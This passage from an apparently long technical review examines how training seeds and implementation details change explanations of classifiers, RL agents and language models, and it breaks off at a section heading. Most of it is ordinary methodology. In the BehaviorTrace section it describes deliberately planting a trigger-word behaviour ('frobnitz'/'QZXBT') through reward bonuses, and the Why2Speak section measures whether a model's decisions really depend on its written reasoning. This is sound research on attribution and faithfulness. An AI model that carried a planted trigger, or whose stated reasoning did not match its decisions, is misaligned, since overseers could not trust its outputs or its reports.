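Part of the reason may be that the networks use different information. People tend to rate high-quality images as more authentic, and the VGG networks' predictions had almost no relationship with authenticity after controlling for image quality. The other four networks captured at least some additional information, so their explanations should differ from the VGG networks' explanations, even though some of them predicted the ratings about equally well.

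Averages also conceal large differences between images. Even with the masking method, some images had correlations above 0.5 between networks.

### Three seeds, three kinds of map

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (October 2026) showed in *The Explainability Illusion* that a new seed can even reverse an explanation. They studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each one as a list of numbers called a token. A separate class token collects information from the patches, and the network's final layer turns it into a prediction. A common way to explain the prediction is to apply that final layer to each patch token instead. This gives every patch a score for, say, "elephant", and people usually expect the patches that show the elephant to score highest.

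Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images, each with an object hidden in random noise. Some models learned to classify the objects, and others learned to match images with paired data, much as some larger models match images with captions. The researchers call a model "aligned" if the object scores higher than the background in at least two thirds of images, "inverted" if it does so in less than one third, and "unexplainable" otherwise.

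Each setup was trained with three seeds. In one of the matching setups, one seed produced an aligned model, one an inverted model and one an unexplainable model. This was not typical, since most setups tended to produce a particular kind of map. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well, so their performance did not indicate which kind of map they had.

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that this can happen in a simple transformer with optimal predictions. A number α in its weights can change without affecting the output for any input. The maps are aligned on average if α is positive and inverted if it is −1 or lower. As α gets very large in either direction, the difference between object and background disappears.

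This result is stronger than the one about gradients in one respect, because the outputs are identical and not just the answers. But it applies only to explanations that use the network's internal state. A gradient with respect to the image would be the same for every α.

The seed's effect on large vision transformers is less clear. All 29 image-caption models from an earlier study were inverted, despite differences in size and training data, so the task seems to have a strong influence. But among classifiers, DeiT-B/16 was aligned on 92% of images and the smaller DeiT-S/16 on only 1.4%. With only one training run of each, the difference could be due to size or chance.

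### Why the results differ so much

Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained only the last few layers, which is probably a large part of why they found such high agreement. Müller and colleagues started from new weights throughout the network.

Agreement also depends on the explanation method. Grad-CAM maps are smooth because they are enlarged from a much coarser grid, and smoothness tends to raise agreement. Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest this is one reason IoU was higher for Grad-CAM than for LIME. They also think the fine detail of the masking method may have lowered its correlations between networks.

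The choice of metric can change the conclusion, even for the same maps. DenseNet161's Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.78 but an IoU of only 0.41. The measure used by Watson and colleagues is stricter, since even a tiny systematic difference can reduce consistency to 0. The low scores for digit classifiers therefore don't necessarily contradict the high correlations for image authenticity.

Some architectures seem to have more stable explanations than others, and it is hard to predict which ones from the stability of their outputs. DenseNet161's predictions were more similar across seeds than VGG19's (correlations of 0.90 and 0.84), but its Grad-CAM maps were less similar.

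Researchers can reasonably start by assuming that detailed explanations will change considerably if the whole network is retrained. But the experiments differ too much to give a typical figure, so researchers need to measure the variation for their own networks and methods.

Combining the predictions of several networks in an ensemble could reduce this variation. Black and colleagues report that simple ensembles doubled the agreement between attributions on average. Watson and colleagues saw almost no improvement from an ensemble of three chest X-ray networks, which had a consistency of 0.34. Madhyastha and Jain instead averaged a single network's weights throughout training. This reduced the variation in performance between seeds by 72% on average, but that figure doesn't measure variation in the explanations. An ensemble's explanation describes the ensemble, so it is of limited use for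 understanding one agent.

### The model's seed and the explainer's seed

When an explanation method is random, its seed affects the explanation, as does the model's seed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* compared the effects of the two seeds using networks that predict how students will do in online courses.

For each of four courses, the thesis trained five networks with different seeds and explained their predictions for the same 100 students. The networks were about equally good, with average balanced accuracy between 0.93 and 0.98 depending on the course. The thesis then explained the best network for each course five times, using a different explainer seed each time. The explanations changed far more with the network's seed than with the explainer's.

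This result may not apply to other explanation methods. The thesis used the Contrastive Explanation Method, which probably involves less randomness than SHAP. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for SHAP on large datasets.

In the thesis, 15 experts in learning science also considered two hypothetical models with the same architecture and accuracy. Three could not imagine such models both identifying a student as struggling but for different reasons. The experts trusted the models less as the disagreement grew, but their trust in two human teaching assistants with the same disagreements stayed about the same.

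With some metrics, researchers can estimate how much of the difference comes from each seed. Suppose the explainer adds random errors that average zero and are about equally large for both models. The expected squared Euclidean distance between two explanations is then

(squared distance due to the models) + (squared distance between two runs on one model)

If the explanations of two models differ by an average squared distance of 0.10, and explanations from two runs on the same model differ by 0.04, about 0.06 is due to the models. This subtraction doesn't work for IoU or rank correlation, but reporting both comparisons is still useful.

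### Using between-seed variation as a baseline

Once researchers know how much explanations vary between seeds, they can judge whether another change has a larger effect. Suppose they train four Breakout agents with the usual reward and a fifth with a new reward. They explain all five on the same screens and define the distance between two agents as 1 minus the average rank correlation of their attributions:

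| Pairs of agents | Distances | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with the usual reward | 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30 | 0.25 |
| The new agent and each of the others | 0.32, 0.35, 0.35, 0.38 | 0.35 |

The first row shows that a new seed alone produces a distance of 0.25, so the new reward adds only about 0.10 to reach 0.35. Without that row, a reader might attribute the full 0.35 to the reward.

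All four distances to the new agent are larger than any distance between the others. This suggests that the reward had an effect, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. If the reward had no effect, the new agent would be a fifth run, and each of the five agents would be equally likely to be the one far from the rest, so the probability that it would be the new one is as high as 1/5.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues proved a general limit in October 2026. With k ordinary runs, this kind of comparison can't guarantee a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the difference. Reaching 0.05 would take 19 runs, and the larger number of pairs doesn't lower the limit.

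Training several agents with the new reward as well is usually more efficient, since four agents per reward are enough to get a p-value below 0.05.

Chen and colleagues used variation between seeds to check claims about what fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) does inside a language model. They used Qwen3-1.7B and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They linked features in one layer to features in a later layer that were active on the same texts, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They measured the distance between two models as 1 minus the IoU of their links.

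The study compared three kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning | Distance between two runs | Distance from the original model | Runs further from the original than any two runs were from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
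| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly changed the links more than a new seed did, including in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. But the distance between two SFT runs was more than half their distance from the original model. Someone who compared the original with only one SFT model could easily attribute to SFT many changes that another run wouldn't reproduce.

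The comparison between SFT and DPO is stronger evidence than the comparison with the original model, because the original is the starting point of every run, not a run itself. After the same 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the original than any of the four DPO runs. If the two methods had the same effect, the two groups would separate completely, as they did here, at most one time in 35.

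GRPO must have changed something despite this result, because the model got better at its task. The GRPO runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, which made the baseline wider than seeds alone would have. A training method could also shift every run in the same direction by less than the usual distance between seeds. Comparing the averages of many runs might detect such a shift, which comparing single runs would miss.

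A baseline is useful only if everything else stays the same, including the hardware. Chen and colleagues found that recomputing the links on a different type of graphics processor could change them about as much as a new seed. In their earlier analysis with mixed processors, none of the four DPO runs fell outside the baseline after 12 steps, two did after 29, and all four did after 60, so the effect seemed to grow with training. With a single type of processor, the counts were three, one and three, and Chen and colleagues withdrew the claim that the effect grew.

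## How do seeds and implementation details affect explanations of agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Explanations of an RL agent can change with the seed for the same reasons as explanations of a classifier, and also because the agent collects its own training data, so chance can change what it learns from. Small details of the code can have the same effect. Most of the evidence is about agents' scores, since few researchers have measured how explanations vary between RL runs. Two studies from 2026 did so with language models, and in both, runs that differed only in the seed supported opposite conclusions.

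### How early chance can grow

Suppose a Breakout agent could tunnel equally well through the left or the right side of the wall. With one seed, a few random moves send the ball through the left side first, and the agent gets a burst of points. Training makes those moves more likely, so the agent spends more of its next games on the left and learns more about scoring there. With another seed, the first breakthrough might be on the right. The two agents could have equal scores but saliency on opposite sides of the wall, and both maps would be correct.

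The strategies may also differ in quality. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) warn that poor random actions early in training can lead an agent to a local optimum, a strategy that small changes can't improve even though a much better one exists. For example, Henderson, Islam and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) that a simulated swimming robot can earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve looks like successful training, so only a video shows that it isn't swimming.

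Chance events early in training can also have lasting effects on the network itself. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents tend to overfit their first experiences, which damages later learning. In one experiment, an affected agent collected data good enough to learn from but couldn't make use of it. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that more recent research attributes the problem less to overfitting and more to causes that are easier to measure, such as neurons that stop responding.

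*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports more than 250,000 experiments on simulated control tasks, with the surprising finding that the distribution of an agent's initial actions was important for performance. This fits the idea that early actions matter because they determine the first data the agent learns from, but performance results alone can't confirm that explanation.

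### Same algorithm, different scores

Henderson and colleagues used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, to train ten agents to control a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). This shows that results from five seeds can be misleading, but not how often, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five and the most uneven split will almost always look significant.

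They also compared three versions of the TRPO code with the same settings. These are the average final rewards over five runs:

| Code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

The Baselines code had the best average on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and by far the worst on HalfCheetah, so no version was simply better written than the others.

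Even the scale of the reward can affect whether an agent learns. With the algorithm DDPG, agents could fail to learn HalfCheetah when every reward was multiplied by a number below 0.01, although this doesn't change which policy is best. The effect varied between tasks.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the details responsible. They listed nine features of the standard PPO code that its paper barely describes or leaves out, such as rescaling the rewards, clipping extreme observations and choosing the initial weights in a particular way. They then trained PPO and TRPO agents with and without such details, using at least 80 agents for each average:

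| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Adding the implementation details raised the reward in all six comparisons, by between 132 and 557 points. Switching from TRPO to PPO made less difference and lowered the reward in two of the six. The details also changed how the agents learned. On Humanoid, the size of PPO's policy changes peaked halfway through training and then fell when the details were included, but tended to keep growing without them.

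Implementations of the same algorithm can still behave differently. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested five PPO implementations on 56 games. Three implementations beat a human professional in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. When the researchers repeated a published comparison using different code for DDPG, two of the three outcomes they tested were reversed. A reported difference between explanations of PPO and DQN agents may therefore not hold for PPO agents from another library.

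A single trained agent's scores can also vary a lot from game to game. Clary and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination of three algorithms and five Atari games, then had each agent play 100 games. The PPO agents averaged 209 points in Breakout, but their scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. In Q\*bert, the scores of individual A2C agents fell into two clusters, and the overall average of 2,425 was one of the least common results. If games in the two clusters reach different screens, explanations averaged over a few games will depend on which games were recorded. Two agents could then appear to differ just because one had more recorded games from the higher-scoring cluster.

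### Coding details that act on explanations directly

None of these studies compared explanations, but some of the details they describe affect what an explanation method measures.

Two teams could get different explanations of the same agent if only one team's code normalizes the inputs before they reach the explanation method. PPO code often normalizes each observation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose an agent balances a pole on a cart, and its network has a gradient of 0.5 for both the normalized speed of the cart and the normalized angle of the pole. If speed has a standard deviation of 2 and angle has one of 0.1, the gradients for the original measurements are 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. A gradient explanation of the normalized inputs would rank the two features equally, while an explanation of the original inputs would give the angle 20 times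 as much weight as the speed.

Hundal and colleagues found another example in two popular implementations of DQN. The network receives several consecutive frames, but some of these don't exist yet at the start of a game. Stable Baselines3 fills the gaps with copies of a frame, while Dopamine fills them with zeros. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input would give Dopamine's blank frames no saliency, whatever the network had learned.

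Another difference is that Stable Baselines3 starts reducing the share of random moves immediately, while Dopamine waits until much later, so their agents train on different data.

### Identical behaviour, different attributions

If the seed changes an agent's strategy, its explanation should change too. To test whether explanations can differ for other reasons, researchers need agents that behave identically. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, produced such agents for a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The Rashomon effect is the existence of models that make the same predictions but rely on different features.

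Gross and colleagues calculated an optimal policy, then trained 100 networks to imitate it. The networks had different seeds but the same training data, so a network's early actions could not affect what data it learned from. The program COOL-MC then computed every situation each network could reach and the probability of each transition. Checking only a sample of games could miss differences, because two policies can have the same success rate in the sample and still act differently in a rare situation. 82 of the networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs.

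Their feature rankings, based on gradients, were not identical. Gross and colleagues list the 21 policies that share their exact ranking with at least one other, and these have nine different rankings between them. The remaining 61 policies apparently each had a ranking of their own. These are the two least similar of the nine:

| Feature | Rank in one policy | Rank in another |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished | 1 | 1 |
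| Fuel | 2 | 3 |
| Taxi's y position | 3 | 4 |
| Taxi's x position | 4 | 2 |
| Passenger | 5 | 5 |
| Destination's y position | 6 | 9 |
| Jobs done | 7 | 7 |
| Passenger's y position | 8 | 6 |
| Destination's x position | 9 | 10 |
| Passenger's x position | 10 | 8 |

Even these have a rank correlation of 0.85, and all nine rankings have the same four features at the top, which would be good agreement for many purposes. The 61 unlisted policies may differ more, since a policy with an unusual ranking is less likely to share it with other policies.

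Some of the differences may also come from states where the policies behave differently. Gross and colleagues averaged the gradients over every state in the training data, including states that a competent taxi never reaches. The full model has 72,064 states, but a combined policy that allows any move chosen by at least one of five networks reaches only 6,209. The check for identical behaviour doesn't cover the states this policy doesn't reach, so the networks could choose different moves there, which would affect the rankings.

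The networks did perform differently when Gross and colleagues gave five of them more jobs than they had been trained for. With six jobs, three still always finished, while the other two finished with probabilities of 50% and 87.5%. With seven jobs, the five probabilities were 100%, 94%, 17.6%, 0% and 0%. Gross and colleagues didn't test whether the feature rankings predict which networks fail, which would be useful to know.

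### BehaviorTrace: which episodes taught the behaviour?

Training-data attribution, which explains an agent's behaviour by the experience it learned from, can also vary between seeds. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested such methods on language models trained by RL, using a set of tools called BehaviorTrace.

Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model was first given ten examples that paired the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". It was then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that receive more reward than the others. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the responses could receive a large reward bonus for containing QZXBT. A good attribution method should identify the responses that received the bonus.

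In a similar earlier experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the responses that received a bonus. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 across three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference, so the bonus responses strengthened the behaviour.

The main method uses gradients. The gradient of a response gives the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. If that direction is similar to the one that makes QZXBT more likely, the method counts the response as a cause of the behaviour. Nautiyal compared this method with a control that ignores direction and ranks responses only by the size of their gradients.

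The direction method identified responses that had received a bonus about as well as the control did. When it selected as many responses as had received a bonus, 38–42% of its choices were correct, compared with 39–42% for the control and about 9% by chance. Large gradients tended to appear in the steps with bonuses, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, and the bonus made rewards unequal. Among the early steps in which the model learned something, the direction method did no better than random selection. It could not have done better, because this version used a single gradient for all the responses in a step.

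Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each response. The training logs didn't contain the responses' text, so this test used new responses from a copy of the model saved at step 100. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a response containing QZXBT above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. By step 100, most responses contained QZXBT, and those without it tended to have low probability under the model. Simply measuring how likely each response was did at least as well as the gradient methods, so Nautiyal adjusted the scores for likelihood.

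| Method (95% interval) | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| Size only | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Someone who looked only at seed 0 would conclude that direction is useless and size is informative. Seed 1 suggests the reverse, and seed 2 suggests that both work.

Before seeing the results, Nautiyal pre-registered a criterion for success, which required direction to be clearly better than both chance and gradient size. No seed met it. Seed 1 came closest but failed because its interval was 0.152 wide, just over the limit of 0.15. Sampling new responses from the same checkpoint, without any retraining, lowered its score to 0.526, with an interval that included chance.

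A new sample for seed 0 scored 0.446, so both of seed 1's scores were higher than both of seed 0's. This is weak evidence of a real difference between the two training runs, because even if the runs were identical, one run's scores would both be higher than the other's one time in three. Nautiyal rightly concludes that two samples per checkpoint aren't enough to tell sampling noise from differences between runs.

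The behaviour also varied by seed. At the end of training, QZXBT appeared in the responses to 20, 8 and 14 of the 20 test prompts.

One of Nautiyal's results held for all three seeds. The gradient of the word QZXBT alone was more similar to a target made from real responses containing the word (0.230, 0.114 and 0.295) than to a target that put the word at the start of an artificial reply (−0.027, 0.002 and −0.111). This suggests that gradients for individual words may be more useful than gradients for whole responses, but it doesn't yet show that word gradients can find the episodes that taught a behaviour.

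The project also had two errors that could easily have gone unnoticed. An early version of the code kept only the first 65,536 of the model's weights, which didn't include those for the trigger words, so its results were meaningless. One training run had also resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the two attempts' files. The run passed a simple check that training had taken place, and only a stricter check revealed the error.

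### Why2Speak: one objective, three conclusions

The model in *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B, reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent.

To test whether the original model's decisions depend on its written reasoning, the study cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without its reasoning, the model nearly always chooses to speak, so some decisions change simply because the reasoning is missing. The study therefore subtracted the first figure from the second. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, shows how much the first half of the reasoning helps to preserve the original decision.

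These are the results after RL training that rewarded only correct decisions:

| Seed | Difference | p-value | What this run alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | 0.020 | Decisions depend slightly on the reasoning |
| 2 | −0.070 | 0.0015 | Half of the real reasoning preserves decisions worse than filler does |
| 3 | +0.110 | 0.00000025 | Decisions depend on the reasoning about as much as before training |

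All three results are statistically significant, but each p-value comes from a single model's decisions, so it can't show whether another training run would give the same result.

The three runs with the faithfulness objective, which also rewarded dependence on the reasoning, scored between +0.063 and +0.110. Pairing one run from each objective gives nine comparisons, and the faithfulness objective looks better in six, worse in two and equal in one. Its average is about 0.06 higher, but the accuracy runs alone span 0.18. None of the six runs exceeded the original model's 0.126, so there is no sign that either objective made decisions more dependent on the reasoning.

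The way GRPO learns may partly explain the variation between seeds. In the original setup, about 15 of every 16 groups of responses gave no training signal because all the responses in the group earned the same reward. Each run therefore learned from a small, partly random selection of its own responses. *Why2Speak* doesn't test this explanation.

### Separating measurement noise from training variation

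When two runs disagree, it helps to know how much they would have disagreed without any retraining. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) measured this for difficulty labels, which mark the maths problems that a language model rarely solves. The same method would also work for explanations.

Chakma and colleagues labelled a problem as hard if the model solved it in no more than 10% of attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, they compared the sets of hard problems using IoU:

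| Comparison | Agreement (IoU) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The same checkpoint, measured twice | 0.798 | 0.202 |
| Checkpoints from different training seeds | 0.751 | 0.249 |

Even without retraining the model, the disagreement is about 81% as large as it is between seeds (0.202 / 0.249). Someone who saw only the 0.751 could easily attribute all of the disagreement between seeds to training.

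The 81% can vary with the experimental setup. With 128 attempts per problem, disagreement fell to 0.123 for the same checkpoint and 0.166 between seeds, a ratio of 74%. Chakma and colleagues advise against comparing the two percentages, because the 81% averages ten pairs of seeds and the 74% uses only one. Still, both disagreement values fell substantially, so much of the original disagreement came from having too few attempts.

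Agreement also depends on how researchers combine repeated measurements. Using all 128 attempts for one estimate gave an agreement of 0.877 between repeated measurements. Splitting them into four blocks of 32, and calling a problem hard only if all four blocks agreed, gave 0.791. For feature attributions, this suggests averaging scores across runs before choosing the top features, rather than choosing them in each run and keeping only those that appear every time.

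The balance between the two sources of variation can differ between types of agent. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested several robot policies that learned from human demonstrations. ACT policies trained with four different seeds on the same number of demonstrations differed no more than chance would allow. SmolVLA policies trained with four seeds on 50 demonstrations succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, and differed mainly in whether the arm started moving. These results are about behaviour, but there is no reason to expect the balance to vary less between agents for explanations.

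To separate the two sources, researchers can train k agents and measure each one r times. If T is the variance between training runs, M is the variance between measurements of one agent, and the errors are independent, the variance of the overall average is

T/k + M/(kr)

Suppose the variance between agents, T, is 0.004 and the variance between measurements of the same agent, M, is 0.002. Averaging 100 measurements of one agent gives a variance of 0.004 + 0.00002 = 0.00402. Averaging two measurements from each of five agents gives 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001, about a quarter as much with a tenth of the measurements. Extra measurements of one agent can't reduce the 0.004 from T. Researchers also need at least two measurements of some agents to estimate T and M separately.

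## What goes wrong when an explanation method is rebuilt from its paper?

A paper rarely contains every detail needed to rebuild its method, so another team has to fill the gaps with its own choices, which can change the explanations. In 2024, two teams published independent attempts to rebuild a method that explains an agent's decisions by the recorded play the agent learned from. One team concluded that the method works. The other confirmed two of the four claims about the method only in a small grid game, the one environment for which it had the original code.

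### How trajectory attribution works

The method comes from *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023). A trajectory is a record of what an agent observed, did and received as reward at each step of a stretch of play. The method is for offline RL, in which an agent learns from such records instead of playing.

Ideally, one would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal from the training data changes a given decision. But even 60 trajectories have about 10¹⁸ possible subsets, and each would need its own training run. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore sort the trajectories into clusters and remove one cluster at a time:

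1. Encode the trajectories. A neural network turns every observation, action and reward into a list of numbers. The average of these lists is the trajectory's embedding. A trajectory with T steps has 3T lists to average.
2. Cluster the embeddings. An algorithm called X-means groups similar embeddings and chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Summarize the dataset. Add up all the embeddings, divide by a constant and apply a softmax. Then do the same for the dataset without each cluster.
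4. Retrain. Train a new agent without each cluster, keeping the algorithm, initial weights and settings the same.
5. Assign the credit. In a given situation, find the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's action. If there are several, credit the cluster whose removal changed the dataset summary the least.

Suppose the original agent moves right. It still moves right when trained without cluster A, but moves left without B and up without C. If both changes in action count equally, B and C are both candidates. If removing B changes the dataset summary by 0.20 and removing C changes it by 0.05, the method attributes the original action to C. This rule is a proxy for choosing the smallest set, since removing a few trajectories usually changes the summary less than removing many.

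Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method in three main environments. One was a grid game in which an agent has to walk around walls and avoid lava to reach a goal. They used 60 trajectories from this game, 717 from the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and 1,000 from the running robot HalfCheetah. X-means found 10, 8 and 10 clusters, respectively. They also applied the method to Breakout.

### Four claims in five environments

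Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested four claims from the original paper:

- Removing a cluster lowers the initial state value, which is an estimate of the future reward an agent can expect at the start of a game.
- The clusters represent recognizable behaviours, such as falling into lava.
- Trajectories far from the agent's current position can influence its decision.
- People can identify the trajectories that determined a decision.

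They used the grid game, Seaquest, HalfCheetah, Breakout and Q\*bert. These are their verdicts, where a dash means that they didn't reach one:

| Claim | Grid | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Breakout | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a cluster lowers the initial value | Confirmed | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Clusters represent behaviours | Confirmed | One of three behaviours found | None found | None found | None found |
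| Distant trajectories matter | Confirmed | – | – | – | – |
| People can identify the trajectories | Inconclusive | – | – | – | – |

The first claim was already doubtful in the original results. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent's value matches or exceeds those of the retrained agents in all three main environments, but their own numbers include several exceptions:

| Environment | Original agent | Agents trained without one cluster | Retrained agents above the original |
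|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.306 | 0.286 to 0.306 | 0 of 10 |
| Seaquest | 86.0 | 3.0 to 89.2 | 2 of 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 131.5 | 83.6 to 138.8 | 3 of 10 |
| Breakout | 1.46 | 1.17 to 1.51 | 2 of 11 |

The claim that removing any cluster lowers the value fails in three of the four environments, though it holds for most clusters in all four. In the grid, eight of the ten retrained agents were within 0.0015 of the original, so even a lower value after every removal there is weak evidence for the claim.

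The claim also needs a baseline. Removing data usually makes an agent worse, whether or not the removed trajectories have anything in common. Removing the same number of randomly chosen trajectories would show whether the clusters matter, and retraining on the full data with a new seed would show how much the value changes by chance.

For the second claim, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same three behaviours in the grid as the original paper: reaching a goal in the top right corner, travelling to a goal through the middle, and falling into lava. These clusters also appeared when they used 250 trajectories or replaced X-means with DBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of points. With 60 trajectories, however, all those in a cluster also had the same length. This pattern disappeared with 250, but the clusters in the original, smaller dataset may have partly reflected length.

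Deshmukh and colleagues illustrate each behaviour with example trajectories but give no rule for deciding when a cluster represents a behaviour, so two careful teams could disagree about the same cluster. In Seaquest, the replication team measured how much time the submarine in each cluster spent refilling its oxygen, how often it was destroyed and how often it fought at the surface. Refilling oxygen was strongly linked to one cluster, but the other two behaviours had no clear match. HalfCheetah's clusters were even harder to interpret by eye because its observations are long lists of measurements.

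### Do distant trajectories matter?

The original evidence for the third claim is mainly one example. In cell (1, 1) of the grid, the agent moves right, and the method attributes that move to a cluster that includes trajectories far from that cell. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reproduced this example with the original code, but they warn that it may take more than one attempt because the clusters vary between runs. Rerunning the code until the example appears doesn't show that the result is typical.

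In their version, the agent trained without the credited cluster no longer preferred moving right and rated all four directions equally. Whether its action counts as "changed" depends on how the code breaks ties. If the code always picked "right" in a tie, the cluster would receive no credit.

They also tried to test the claim more systematically. In a larger 11 × 11 grid with 300 trajectories, they calculated the average distance between each cell and the trajectories the method credited there. With both clustering algorithms, most of these averages were above 6.

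This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method always credits a whole cluster. Suppose a cluster contains one trajectory that passes through the cell and seven that stay far away. Even if only the first matters, the other seven share the credit and raise the average distance. Cluster size seemed to affect the results. DBSCAN produced some very small clusters, and average distances were shortest for the cells where the method credited only one or two trajectories. Retraining with only the distant members of a cluster removed would be a more direct test.

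### Why cluster credit is hard to compare between runs

The method can also summarize an agent by the share of its decisions credited to each cluster. In the original grid results, three clusters received 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the credit, and the other seven received none. These shares are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight decisions. The results include no measure of variation between runs.

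The shares probably do vary, because the clusters themselves can change each time the code runs, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues found. Researchers could average each cluster's share over several runs, but the numbering of the clusters would make the averages hard to interpret. X-means gives the clusters arbitrary numbers, so "cluster 2" in one run has no particular connection to "cluster 2" in another. The original paper and the replication show how the numbers can change:

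| Behaviour | Cluster in the original | Cluster in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: reaching a goal in the top right corner | 1 | 1 |
| Grid: travelling to a goal through the middle | 3 | 6 |
| Grid: falling into lava | 9 | 2 |
| Seaquest: refilling oxygen | 4 | 7 |

Suppose the lava cluster receives half of the credit in each of five runs, but is numbered 2 in one run and 9 in the other four. If cluster 2 receives no credit in those four runs, its average credit is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, even though the explanation was the same in every run.

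Researchers could instead match clusters between runs by the trajectories they share, measured by intersection over union (IoU). This works only if the runs use the same trajectories and group them similarly. If the groups differ too much, researchers could give each trajectory its cluster's credit and compare each trajectory's credit across runs.

### An agreement between two algorithms

The numbering problem doesn't arise when two agents share one set of clusters. Deshmukh and colleagues compared two such agents in Seaquest, trained on the same data with discrete SAC and discrete BCQ. The two most credited clusters received 31% and 26% of the credit with SAC, and 32% and 24% with BCQ. No cluster's share differed between the agents by more than about five percentage points. They concluded that the method gives consistent insights across algorithms.

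Part of this agreement could come from the method. Its last step chooses between candidate clusters by how much removing each one changes the dataset summary. That change depends only on the data, so it is the same for both agents. The two most credited clusters were also the two with the smallest changes. Two agents that learned quite different things from the data could therefore still get similar explanations.

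The published numbers also seem to contain an error. For each cluster, Deshmukh and colleagues report how often the retrained agent's action differed from the original agent's. All eight rates for SAC match those for BCQ to four decimal places. Two different algorithms would almost never produce this by chance, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

The rates are another reason for caution. They range from 90% to 94%, so the retrained agents nearly always chose a different action, whichever cluster was missing. Every cluster may affect almost every decision, or retraining on slightly different data could change most actions in a game with many similar moves, even if the missing trajectories were irrelevant to those actions. A control agent trained on the full dataset with a new seed would help distinguish these explanations, but the original paper doesn't report one.

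### The human study

Deshmukh and colleagues asked 10 people which trajectory best explained an agent's action in the grid game, and 70% of the answers were trajectories that the method had credited. When people could select several trajectories, on average nine of the ten chose one of the credited trajectories, but another credited trajectory was chosen no more often than a random one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the study with 20 people and two situations. Each time, people saw two credited trajectories, one random trajectory and one from a different cluster. About 72.5% of answers to the first question named a credited trajectory. When people had to select all the relevant trajectories, they identified the credited ones in about 63% of cases.

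The 72.5% is only 22.5 points above the 50% that guessing would give, since two of the four options were correct. With 20 people and two situations, it corresponds to 29 of 40 answers. If the answers were independent, the probability of getting at least 29 by guessing would be about 0.003, so people probably did better than chance. But the answers concern only two situations, and an unusually easy one would affect all 20 people. The 63% is harder to interpret, because someone who selected every option would also have selected all the credited ones.

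Although Abdel Sadek and colleagues got results close to the original ones, they decided that neither study was large enough to confirm the claim. The similar percentage makes the original result less likely to be a fluke, but it doesn't show that the result would hold for other situations or games.

### A second team, a different verdict

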